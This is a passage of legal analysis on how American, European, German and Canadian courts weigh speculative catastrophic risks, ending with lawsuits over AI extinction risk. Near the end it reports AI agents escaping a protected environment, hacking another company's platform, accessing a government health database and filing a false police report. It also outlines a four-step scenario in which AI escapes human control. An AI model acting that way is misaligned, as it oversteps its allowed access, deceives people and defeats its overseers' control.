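In the 1960s Clarence Brandenburg, the leader of a Ku Klux Klan group in Ohio, invited a television reporter to film a rally on a farm. The film showed hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. Brandenburg said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken." He also promised that 400,000 people would march on Congress on July 4. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

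In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to have that effect. Lawyers usually divide this test into intent, imminence and likelihood.

The Court did not overrule *Dennis*. In a footnote, it said that *Dennis* had rested on the same principle. That is hard to reconcile with Vinson's opinion, in which he refused to make either immediacy or the probability of success the test. In practice, *Brandenburg* replaced Hand's formula in cases about advocacy. Fornieri, in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a commentary for students, describes the decision as still the controlling precedent.

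Suppose a small sect preaches that its members should one day release an engineered virus, and experts think there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will eventually do so and kill 100 million people. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths. A court applying Hand's formula would probably let the state ban the preaching, but a court applying *Brandenburg* could not, because the release is neither imminent nor likely. Yet *Brandenburg* would let the state punish a speaker who urges an angry crowd already holding bricks to smash a shop window, even though the damage would be a few hundred dollars.

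There is a case for requiring imminence whether speech threatens a window or 100 million lives, though ignoring that difference may seem perverse. A distant danger leaves time for other people to answer the speech and for the police to watch the sect. The state can still arrest members who try to obtain the virus, and the Court distinguished abstract teaching from "preparing a group for violent action." Imminence also makes the forecast easier to check. Jackson had already observed in *Dennis* that in a case about a street-corner speech, the danger has either matured by the time of the trial or was never there, so the judge does not have to predict it.

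Jackson also saw that if the government has to wait until violence is about to begin, a careful conspiracy is safe throughout its "period of incubation," and by the time anyone can see the danger it may be too late. This objection is serious when a harm gives no warning, since a person carrying a vial may not be noticed the way a crowd with bricks would be.

*Brandenburg* covers advocacy of lawbreaking, but it does not settle what the government may do about technical information that would be dangerous whatever its publisher intends. The leading cases on that question involve prior restraints.

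### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* and then the *Washington Post* began printing parts of a classified history of American decisions about Vietnam, and the government asked the courts to stop them. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers four days after hearing argument. The Court's opinion, only a few sentences long, held that the government had not met its heavy burden, and the justices gave their reasons separately.

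In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice Stewart was convinced that some of the documents should stay secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Only Justice White joined his opinion, but the newspapers would have lost without those two votes, and lawyers usually treat Stewart's words as the standard.

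This standard is far more demanding than Hand's formula. Because the damage must "surely" result, courts have almost no room to discount a great harm by its improbability. Even nearly certain damage can fall short if it is indirect, slow or reparable. White was confident that the documents would do "substantial damage to public interests," but he still voted to let the newspapers print them.

Justice Brennan objected that the government had argued throughout that publication "could," "might" or "may" cause harm. In his view, no court could block publication on the basis of conjecture, even for a few days while it studied the matter. He allowed a very narrow exception for information such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, and was willing to assume it might extend to information that would set off a nuclear holocaust.

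White also pointed out that if the government had won, the documents would have stayed secret, so later courts could not have seen what kind of material was dangerous enough to suppress. A successful prior restraint therefore hides the evidence needed to judge whether it was justified. If the government instead prosecutes a newspaper after publication, which White thought might be possible, a court can at least look at what happened next.

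### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the U.S. Department of Energy to check the technical details of "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It," an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland. Officials replied that much of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

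In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Robert Warren, a federal trial judge in Milwaukee, barred the magazine from publishing the technical sections of its hydrogen bomb article while the case continued. Warren accepted that building the bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists. But only five countries had the weapon, and he thought the article could help a medium-sized country develop it faster by steering it away from some approaches that would fail. He recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had failed to account fully for how neutrons from one fission can cause further fissions, and that no nuclear physicist noticed the oversight for about a year.

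Warren decided the case on a "disparity of risk." If he wrongly stopped the article, he would infringe important rights, but a later court could correct him. If he wrongly allowed it, the mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He acknowledged that only time could give "a definitive answer" as to whether the choice was really so stark.

Warren held that the government had met Stewart's standard, but his findings support this poorly. Stewart required that publication would surely cause immediate damage. Warren found only that the article "could" save a country time in developing a weapon, which is the kind of language Brennan had objected to. It is also not obvious that speeding up a weapons program that takes years counts as immediate damage.

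A court can lift a ban on an article later, but it cannot make readers forget what has been published. That is a good argument for a short delay while the court examines the evidence. It is a weaker argument for a permanent ban, because the government could say the same about nearly any secret, including the Pentagon Papers.

Warren also counted the risk of annihilation only as a reason against publication. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, had told him that the article would make the country safer by showing that security depends on informed debate and not on secrecy. If Knoll was right, suppressing the article might have made nuclear war slightly more likely. Warren's reply that the public did not need technical details to debate nuclear policy was sensible, but it was also a prediction.

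The magazine appealed, but no higher court ruled on the case. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account, reports that the Madison newspaper *The Press Connection* printed a letter containing secret information about the bomb on September 16, 1979. The government gave up once other publications had revealed the secret, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*

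Nobody ever tested Warren's prediction. His order kept the article from readers for about six months, so during that time it could not help anyone build a hydrogen bomb. After a Madison newspaper published the letter, an investigator could not have determined whether it helped a country build a bomb sooner, because nobody knew when that country would have built one without it. India in 1998 and North Korea in 2017 claimed to have tested hydrogen bombs, but neither was likely to disclose that it had learned from the letter. The nuclear war Warren feared has not happened in the decades since, but that is weak evidence against his claim, because he said only that a wrong ruling could lead to one.

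### What a tiny probability can justify

Warren never said how probable annihilation was. Under Hand's formula, the answer may hardly matter. About eight billion people are alive today, so if a publication has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is

0.000001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 deaths.

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to an expected loss of 8,000 lives, and most governments would restrict a good deal of speech to save that many. Even at one in a billion, the expected loss is eight deaths.

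The lowest probability of harm that would justify a restriction is B / G, the burden of the restriction divided by the gravity of the harm. Suppose a legislature thinks that banning a book is as bad as 100 deaths. By this rule, it should ban any book with more than a 1 in 80 million chance of ending humanity. If it also counts future generations, and expects them to include a hundred times as many people as are alive now, the threshold drops to about 1 in 8 billion.

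Nobody can tell a risk of 1 in 80 million from no risk at all. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 240 million independent trials without a catastrophe to rule it out. A censor would therefore need only a story that is not strictly impossible. The book's defenders could reply that it might inspire a scientist who later stops a deadly pandemic. The decision would then depend on the difference between two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. Philosophers call a version of this problem "Pascal's mugging."

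The problem is worse when the formula counts the whole risk rather than the amount by which a restriction reduces it. If a ban lowers a one-in-a-million risk by only a tenth, because other people will publish the information anyway, it prevents 800 expected deaths instead of 8,000. Warren's order delayed publication by about six months. But even after this correction, a large enough catastrophe will outweigh any burden on speech when the ban hardly reduces the risk.

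### A minimum probability

One solution is to ignore dangers below a certain probability, however severe. Masur (2007), in *Probability Thresholds*, argues that the Supreme Court already does this when free speech conflicts with national security, though scholars and lower courts had assumed that judges should weigh costs against benefits. If the threshold were 1%, the Court would give no weight to a one-in-a-million chance of eight billion deaths.

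Masur thinks courts need this rule because they would otherwise overestimate the dangers of speech. The government, which wants the restriction, usually has better information than the people who oppose it. Judges, like other people without training in risk, also exaggerate dangers that are very improbable but frightening. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, but a frightened judge takes it to be one in 10,000. The judge would then put the expected loss at 800,000 deaths instead of 8,000. With a floor of 1%, the mistake has no effect, because the judge would disregard the danger either way.

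*Brandenburg*'s requirement that lawless action be likely in effect sets a minimum probability, and Stewart's word "surely" sets one close to certainty. But in *Holder*, the 2010 case about training for terrorist groups, the majority accepted the government's account of how peaceful lessons might help terrorists without asking how probable it was. In 2025 the Court accepted that China might use TikTok's data, again without estimating the probability. Masur's description therefore seems truer of advocacy and prior restraint cases than of national security cases in general.

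The main objection to a fixed minimum probability is that it can make courts ignore catastrophic risks. With a minimum of 1%, a court would disregard a 0.9% chance of eight billion deaths, an expected loss of 72 million lives, but would consider a 1.1% chance of a thousand deaths, an expected loss of 11.

Whether a danger reaches the probability floor can also depend on how someone describes it. If the floor is 1%, a catastrophe with a 0.5% chance of happening each year falls below it, but if that risk stays the same for a century, the total chance is about 39%. Ten independent dangers of 0.5% each would also fall below the floor, although the chance that at least one happens is nearly 5%. A court that used a floor would have to specify what period it covers and which dangers to count together.

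*The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2007), a *Harvard Law Review* survey, argues for weighing expected harm in a case where the danger was to a constitutional right. Congress had banned a method of abortion, and doctors disagreed about whether it was ever medically necessary. The Court upheld the ban because of that disagreement. The survey objects that, if any uncertainty is enough to justify deferring to Congress, a law with a 75% chance of blocking necessary abortions is as constitutional as one with a 25% chance. It argues that courts should discount the gravity of the harm by its probability, much as Hand did. It also notes that in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 climate change case, the Court treated the "enormity" of the potential harm as a reason to worry less about certainty.

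This gives Hand's formula only modest support. The climate ruling concerned who may sue, not when the government may restrict a right, and in 2022 the Court held that the Constitution does not protect abortion. But the survey's objection also applies to a probability floor, because a court that uses one treats all probabilities below it alike, even when they are very different.

A court could compromise by lowering the minimum probability it requires as the harm grows, but never to zero. It might require at least a 10% chance of a harm to a few people and a 0.1% chance of a harm to everyone, and disregard any estimate that experts cannot distinguish from zero. It would then consider the 0.9% chance of extinction but not the one-in-a-million chance.

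A probability floor is useful only if someone can estimate the probability of the harm, so the distinction between risk and uncertainty matters here. The article *'We simply do not know'* describes a case between the two, in which analysts can only place the probability within a range, such as 1% to 10%. People disagree about whether anyone can estimate even a range for extinction caused by AI.

### Extinction from AI

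In May 2023, hundreds of public figures signed a statement warning that AI might cause human extinction. Kogan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk, and the First Amendment*, argues that American regulators can do little about this fear, because AI output is often protected speech and advanced AI is unlikely to be dangerous enough to override that protection. Bartholdi (2026), in *AI + 1A*, agrees that AI output is often protected speech, while Salib disagrees. Kogan welcomes the limits on regulators because the First Amendment will stop needless regulation of speculative risks and let the country benefit from the technology.

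The strength of this argument depends on which test a court applies. Under *Brandenburg* or Stewart's standard, a danger that may arrive in twenty years cannot justify a restriction, however large the danger is. Under Hand's formula, showing that extinction is unlikely would not be enough, since even a 0.1% chance amounts to eight million expected deaths. Under intermediate scrutiny, as in *TikTok*, the government would need only a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. Kogan's conclusion also rests partly on a judgment about the facts as of early 2025, which later findings about AI systems could strengthen or undermine.

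Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that governments should act on risks they cannot quantify. He is replying to computer scientists who argued in *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can put a meaningful number on the risk of extinction, and that the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." Tokson answers that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing law, and that governments already act on estimates and guesses about pandemics and climate change. He cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, though he accepts that this is only their best guess.

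For such cases Tokson recommends "maximin," which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of regulating AI is slower progress and the worst result of not regulating it is extinction, a government following maximin should regulate. Maximin does not use probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody knows them. But it also treats a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction the same as a one-in-two chance, so it has the same problem as Hand's formula in a more extreme form. Tokson avoids this by applying maximin only when the risk is "nontrivial," which sets a minimum probability without giving a number. A government cannot know whether a risk exceeds that minimum without a rough estimate of its probability.

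Maximin also doesn't help if regulation has a disastrous worst case of its own, such as a less careful country building the technology first. Tokson allows that regulation could be unjustified if its likely drawbacks outweigh AI's likely harms, even when both are uncertain.

He thinks rough estimates are possible. A forecaster can split an extinction scenario into parts, estimate the probability of each part assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the probabilities. In one such scenario, people build AI that is more capable than humans in general, fail to align it with human goals, and die out as other species did when a more capable one displaced them. Each part has some precedent. Programs already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted all of it. Other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came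 to dominate the earth's ecosystems.

If the three probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the result is 3%. An optimist might choose 20%, 10% and 5%, which gives 0.1%, and a pessimist 80%, 50% and 50%, which gives 20%. The precedents do not clearly rule out any of these figures, yet the highest result is 200 times the lowest. The engineers Weinberg described multiplied probabilities in the same way to estimate the risk of a reactor accident, but they knew how often the components failed, and nobody has a failure rate for AI more capable than humans. The method is still useful for finding which part of the scenario people disagree about.

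Kogan and Tokson can both be right, because Kogan is writing about what courts will allow and Tokson about what legislatures should do. A risk might be serious enough to justify rules on how companies test their products but still too uncertain to justify censorship.

### Keeping AI research secret

A law that classified AI research would be censorship on almost any view. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers one modeled on the Atomic Energy Act, under which officials could keep dangerous findings secret, even findings made outside government. Mark and Scher both work for organizations concerned with the risks of advanced AI and support such a policy in principle, so they had no reason to exaggerate the legal obstacles.

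Mark and Scher expect those obstacles to be severe. As the Pentagon Papers showed, classifying a document does not stop a newspaper from printing it. The government would have to ask a court for an order, which would be a prior restraint, and the court would want hard evidence of direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of destruction by AI, and might be none before the Supreme Court had to decide. Warren's ruling would not help the government much, because it does not bind other courts.

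Even with better evidence that AI is destructive, the government would find it hard to show that publishing a paper causes "immediate" harm. A paper about a more efficient way to train AI does not hurt anybody when it appears. Someone has to read it, build a system with it and then misuse the system or lose control of it, which might take years. As with Morland's article, the government would be predicting that a publication would speed up something dangerous. Proving the danger in court might also reveal more dangerous information. Mark and Scher note that the government often avoids prosecuting people who leak secrets because a trial could reveal more of them.

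Mark and Scher think a law that required companies to get a license before releasing an AI model would have a better chance in court. If courts treated the license as a restraint on speech, the government might need clear criteria, prompt decisions and judicial review, but it would not have to meet Stewart's standard. They cite *Holder*, where the government did not have to prove that either terrorist group was about to attack. They expect courts to be more receptive to evidence that AI could help people make biological weapons than to warnings that humans could lose control of AI, which some judges may find too abstract.

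Early in the Second World War, the physicist Leo Szilard and some of his colleagues held back papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. According to a history of classification that Mark and Scher quote, the most important was probably a report that carbon would work very well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon themselves, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Nobody knows how far they would have gotten with the right figure, but the danger was unusually specific, because a single published measurement could have shown them their mistake. The physicists also withheld the paper voluntarily, so no judge had to predict the harm.

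## Risk thresholds in regulation and in other constitutions

Regulators of chemicals, drugs and reactors also have to decide which risks are too small or too poorly supported to act on, and courts in several countries have set thresholds for those decisions. These thresholds differ from the American free-speech tests mainly in what the government has to prove. Often it needs evidence only that the risk exists, not that anyone will be hurt.

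### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Benzene, a chemical found in gasoline and many solvents, can cause leukemia in people who breathe a lot of it. From 1971 a federal standard limited it in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm). In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit to 1 ppm. OSHA had studies of heavily exposed workers, including one that found seven more leukemia deaths than expected among about 600 people over 25 years, but it had no direct evidence of leukemia at 10 ppm. It relied on a policy of presuming, until somebody proves otherwise, that no dose of a carcinogen is safe, and of setting the limit as low as industry could manage.

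In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected OSHA's new limit on workplace exposure to benzene by five votes to four. Justice Stevens wrote the leading opinion, and three other justices joined its central part. They held that OSHA must find a "significant risk" before it tightens a limit, because a workplace can be safe without being free of risk.

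Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well want to reduce a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing gasoline vapor will be fatal. He left OSHA to choose a point between the two. The figures are not quite comparable, since one is for a single drink and the other for regular exposure. Two such drinks a day for 70 years carry a total risk of about 1 in 20,000, which is much harder to dismiss.

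An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career that is 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is close to Stevens's example of a significant risk. OSHA might have done better to accept its opponents' estimate and call the risk significant, but it refused to rely on the figure and made no finding of its own about the size of the risk.

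Stevens, here joined by only two justices, also wrote that OSHA had to show that a significant risk at 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not." A worker's chance of dying can be as low as one in a thousand, but OSHA must be more than 50% confident that the chance is that high. Suppose OSHA thinks there is a 60% chance that the true risk is one in a thousand and a 40% chance that it is zero. It should then expect 60 deaths among 100,000 workers, and it may act. If the percentages are reversed, it should expect 40 deaths but may not act.

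OSHA did not need anything like scientific certainty, and Stevens said it did not have to wait for workers to die. It could make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. It could also require medical tests for workers exposed to levels below the limit, and lower the limit if the results showed harm. Such testing lets regulators keep collecting evidence after they act, which a complete ban would prevent.

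*Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*, a law review note, quotes Stevens telling a lawyer at oral argument, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." In 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time with an estimate that 10 ppm would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 people over a working lifetime. If that estimate was even roughly right, requiring a finding delayed a badly needed rule by nine years.

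The justices were interpreting a statute, not the Constitution. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes required opponents of a rule to prove that a toxic substance was safe. So Congress can largely choose the threshold when no specially protected right is at stake.

### Precaution without proof in Europe

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It covers threats of serious or irreversible damage and only cost-effective measures against them. The declaration does not say how much evidence is needed to show that such a threat exists. Janssen and van Asselt, who study how European courts use the principle, note that it has no single accepted definition.

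The European Union's Court of First Instance answered this question in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). Farmers had been adding small doses of the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make pigs and poultry grow faster. Governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, so that related drugs would stop working in hospitals. The Council, which represents the member states, withdrew permission for the additive in 1998. Pfizer, the manufacturer, objected that nobody had shown that the feared harm had happened to a single patient. The Union's own scientific committee had advised that the additive posed no immediate risk.

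The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims, according to a summary by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Under the court's rule, quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, an article on its case law, regulators do not need "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk is real or the effects would be serious. But they may not act on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture." They must first carry out a risk assessment that considers how probable and how serious the harm is.

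The Council could satisfy this rule by pointing to intermediate signs. Scientists had found resistant bacteria in farm animals and had some evidence that resistance could spread between bacteria, including a Danish experiment on rats. The Council could also depart from its committee's advice, provided it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. Waiting would have tested the forecast more directly, but banning the additive after resistance had spread through hospitals would not have reversed it.

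Stevens was concerned mainly with the size of a risk, and the European judges with the evidence for it. If scientists had good evidence of a danger but could not say whether it was large, a company might therefore lose in Europe and win under the Benzene rule.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, extend the principle to artificial intelligence. They argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction, even though scientists disagree about its probability. Their reasons are that the harm would be so great and that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero." *Pfizer* supports them in part, since it does not require certainty. But almost any activity carries some risk, and the European court said that regulators cannot aim for zero risk. Druzin and colleagues therefore need evidence that the danger is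 more than conjecture, not just agreement that nobody can exclude it. They also want to turn a power to act into a duty, a step the German Constitutional Court had considered in 1978.

### The risk that everyone must bear

In the 1970s West Germany was building a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar. A nearby farmer sued to stop it, and an administrative court asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act could lawfully permit such a reactor. The German constitution obliges the state to protect life, so the complaint was that the legislature had restricted too little.

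In the Kalkar decision (1978), the Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It reasoned that no law could exclude every danger with absolute certainty, and that demanding this would end almost all licensing of technology. The Act required whatever precautions the current state of science and technology called for. If engineers could not yet provide them, officials had to refuse the license. Once experts could rule out an accident by the standards of "practical reason," any remaining uncertainty was a residual risk that all citizens had to bear.

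The court set no numerical threshold. The threshold depends on what experts know, so a risk that is residual today may require new precautions after a discovery. The judges accepted that the future of breeder reactors was uncertain and left the legislature and the government to assess it, but added that the legislature might have to reconsider if events undermined its assumptions. Builders finished the reactor in the mid-1980s, but it never went into operation and so produced no such events.

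### Three levels of review for forecasts

The same German court explained in its Co-determination decision (1979) how closely it would examine a legislature's forecasts. A 1976 law gave employees half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 workers, although the shareholders' side could normally break a tie. Companies and employers' associations predicted that the law would paralyze firms and upset wage bargaining, which the legislature had predicted would not happen.

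The court held that a legislature may act despite uncertainty about a law's effects, but remains subject to review. A forecast is a judgment about probability, and the legislature must be able to show its basis. How closely the court reviews the forecast depends on the subject, how far a reliable judgment about it is possible, and the importance of the interests at stake.

At the most lenient level, the court intervenes only if the forecast is plainly wrong. It used this approach for a treaty with East Germany. At the middle level, the forecast must be tenable, meaning that the legislature used the sources available to it and reasoned sensibly from them. At the strictest level, the judges examine the substance of the forecast themselves. They did so in 1958, when Bavaria restricted new pharmacies for fear that too much competition would make pharmacists careless with drugs. The court was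 not persuaded, partly because other countries without such a restriction had not suffered the predicted harm.

The court applied the middle level of review to the co-determination law and upheld it. The legislature had drawn on an expert commission's study of firms where employees already sat on boards. The court added that the legislature would have to correct the law if its forecast proved wrong.

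*Turner* resembles the German court's middle level of review, since American courts also ask whether Congress drew reasonable inferences from evidence. But American judges choose the level of review mostly based on the right and how the law restricts it, while the German court also considers whether a reliable forecast is possible. When a law restricts an important right to prevent an unprecedented disaster, German judges therefore have reason to review it more closely, because the right is important, but also to defer more, because the disaster is hard to forecast.

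### Reasoned apprehension in Canada

The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows limits on rights only if the government can show that they are "demonstrably justified," but the Supreme Court of Canada has often accepted less than proof of harm. In *R. v. Butler* (1992), social scientists disagreed about whether violent or degrading pornography makes men more likely to harm women. The court still upheld a criminal ban on obscene material because Parliament had a "reasoned apprehension of harm." In *Brown*, the violent video games case, American judges considered similarly disputed studies and ruled against the state.

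The court went further in *Harper v. Canada* (2004). Parliament had capped spending on election advertising by groups other than parties and candidates at $150,000 nationally and $3,000 in any one district. The government feared that rich groups would drown out everyone else, but it could not show that this had happened. Six of the nine justices upheld the limits. They thought the harm was difficult or even impossible to measure, so a reasoned apprehension of it was enough. The dissenters objected that the danger was hypothetical.

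The Supreme Court of Canada has still struck down restrictions when the government did not present enough evidence for them. In *Thomson Newspapers v. Canada* (1998), it struck down a ban on publishing new opinion polls in the last three days of an election campaign. The government had little evidence that inaccurate polls misled voters, and most of the justices did not think voters were so easily misled. In 1995 the court had also struck down a ban on tobacco advertising, partly because the government refused to disclose its own research on less restrictive alternatives.

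The Canadian approach makes sense where nobody could obtain better evidence. But like Benjamin's presumption, it gives a government a reason to describe the harm in terms nobody can measure. The tobacco case suggests a partial remedy, which is to accept an apprehension of harm only after the government shows what it looked for and what it found.

### Suing to stop a harm that has not happened

When a private person asks a court to prevent a disaster, there may be no legislative forecast for the judge to defer to. In an American federal court, the plaintiff must first show standing, meaning a personal injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The leading case on future injuries is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a new surveillance law because they feared the government would use it to intercept their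 conversations with people abroad. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that theirs was not.

The majority counted five things that would have to happen. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose this law over its other powers, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting something, and catch a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Even if each step had an 80% chance once the earlier steps had happened, the chance of all five would be only about 33%. The plaintiffs had also spent money to avoid surveillance, but the Court held that spending money because of a hypothetical fear does not create standing. In a footnote, it accepted that a "substantial risk" of harm has sometimes been enough, and later decisions have repeated that alternative.

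Surveillance is secret, so the plaintiffs could hardly have proved more. That June, documents leaked by the contractor Edward Snowden revealed how extensive the government's surveillance was.

Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator on the French-Swiss border, feared that its collisions might create tiny black holes that would swallow the earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the earth. Two men sued the U.S. government in Hawaii in 2008 because it had helped pay for the collider. A federal appeals court ended the case in 2010, holding that a speculative fear is not an injury and that an order against the U.S. government would not stop a machine the government did not control.

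A German woman living in Zurich took a different route and asked the German courts to make their government intervene. The Constitutional Court refused to take up her complaint in February 2010. It applied the standard of practical reason from Kalkar and held that general distrust of the laws of physics does not amount to a reasonable doubt. Someone who doubts a scientific claim has to engage competently with the attempts to refute it. The court also held that the size of the feared harm, even the destruction of the earth, did not excuse her from explaining how the experiments could cause it. Otherwise anyone could stop any research project by inventing a sufficiently terrible warning about it. This approach addresses the problem of tiny probabilities in Hand's formula without setting a numerical threshold, because the court does not multiply probability by harm until someone has offered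 a mechanism that makes scientific sense.

### Lawsuits against AI companies

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and advocate for AI safety, sued OpenAI in 2025 to keep its products out of Hawaii until the company adopted better safeguards. In his Scientific American article *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt argued that the products could do irreparable harm. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii applied *Clapper* and dismissed the suit. The judge pointed to Hunt's repeated statements that AI "could," "may" or "might" cause harm. Hunt had also failed to show that these harms would affect him differently from other residents.

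OpenAI did not seem to dispute that AI carries some risks. But the judge noted that its competitors could keep selling similar systems in Hawaii, so an order against OpenAI alone might not make anyone safer. Any company in a crowded industry can make that argument, so standing is especially hard to establish when several companies together create the danger. Hunt cited *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 climate case, but the judge replied that Congress had expressly authorized that kind of challenge. The judge allowed Hunt to revise most of the claims. According to *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025), the company answered the next request with the same two objections, that the injuries were only possible and that an order against it would not cure them.

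Lawyers were still discouraging such lawsuits a year later, as a Law360 headline from September 2026 shows: "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say." *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a forum post from the same year by a non-lawyer, offers a plausible explanation: American law is good at stopping people from repeating roughly what has already killed somebody. Much therefore depends on what counts as roughly the same. The post compares building unsafe AI to building a bridge with poor materials. A court might accept that comparison for a system that has already injured people, but would find it harder to accept for one that nobody has built.

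Four nonprofit groups sued anyway in November 2026, asking a California state court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Suing five companies partly avoids the objection that defeated Hunt, though developers elsewhere could continue.

The groups also say they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat. The Supreme Court rejected similar spending as a basis for standing in *Clapper*, but state courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. California's highest court held in 2023 that an organization can sue under the state's unfair competition law if it diverted resources to counter a practice that threatened its mission. The groups can therefore point to a present injury, which may let them sue over a predicted catastrophe.

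Plaintiffs who want to halt the development of new AI models would still have to persuade a judge. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with incidents that have already happened. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform. Other agents accessed an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A court can verify these events, but they would more easily justify an order to contain the agents than a freeze on every new model.

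The groups rely largely on the companies' own forecasts to argue for the freeze. They cite the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly," and the company's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. This gives them an advantage over the collider plaintiffs, because the physicists who ran the collider denied any danger. Amodei's estimate shows that an expert is worried, but the court cannot check it because it has no date and does not define the bad outcome.

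### What happens to a forecast nobody can test

American courts usually require evidence of the harm itself when a state restricts speech because of its content. Federal courts will hear a private plaintiff's claim about a future injury only if the injury is nearly certain, or at least a substantial risk. A forecast that nobody can test will usually fail under either rule, even if the theory behind it is good. OSHA, the European Union and, in many cases, the German and Canadian legislatures need evidence only of the risk, so an untestable forecast can succeed if its supporters can explain its basis.

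Weinberg's example of low-level radiation shows how these standards differ. A European regulator could probably act under *Pfizer* on a reasoned extrapolation from higher doses. OSHA could too, if the extrapolation showed that a significant risk was more likely than not. A state that had to prove an actual harm would lose. A bare warning that some new technology will end in disaster "some day" should fail in all these systems, except where a court defers so heavily that it asks only whether the legislature was plainly wrong. Such deference protects the forecasts that least deserve it, because nobody can show that a legislature was plainly wrong to rely on a forecast with no date and no mechanism.

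The result also depends on who relies on the forecast. Because the government in *Harper* had already passed a law, it could rely on a harm that was nearly impossible to measure. The neighbor at Kalkar had no law supporting his claim, and the same kind of uncertainty counted against him.

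## Whether forecasts of catastrophe from AI can be tested

*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade." Unlike most predictions of disaster from AI, this one has a deadline. But human survival past the deadline would not refute it, because Coxon claimed only that AI could kill everyone by then.

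A warning of catastrophe from AI depends on several claims, some of which are much easier to check than others. A legislature can therefore assess each claim separately instead of accepting or rejecting the whole warning.

### Four links

Arguments that AI will escape human control usually have four steps: companies build systems above some level of capability, the systems acquire aims their makers did not intend, people fail to correct the systems or shut them down, and the result is a catastrophe. These steps do not cover every danger, since a terrorist might use an obedient AI to design a virus.

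The claim about capability can be tested by waiting if the forecaster gives a date and a definition. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers in the world if it could not have both. If no company would make that choice by the start of 2028, the forecast will look worse, although somebody will have to judge what a company would choose. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If a government did, it would remove the test, as Congress did when it ordered cable companies to carry local stations.

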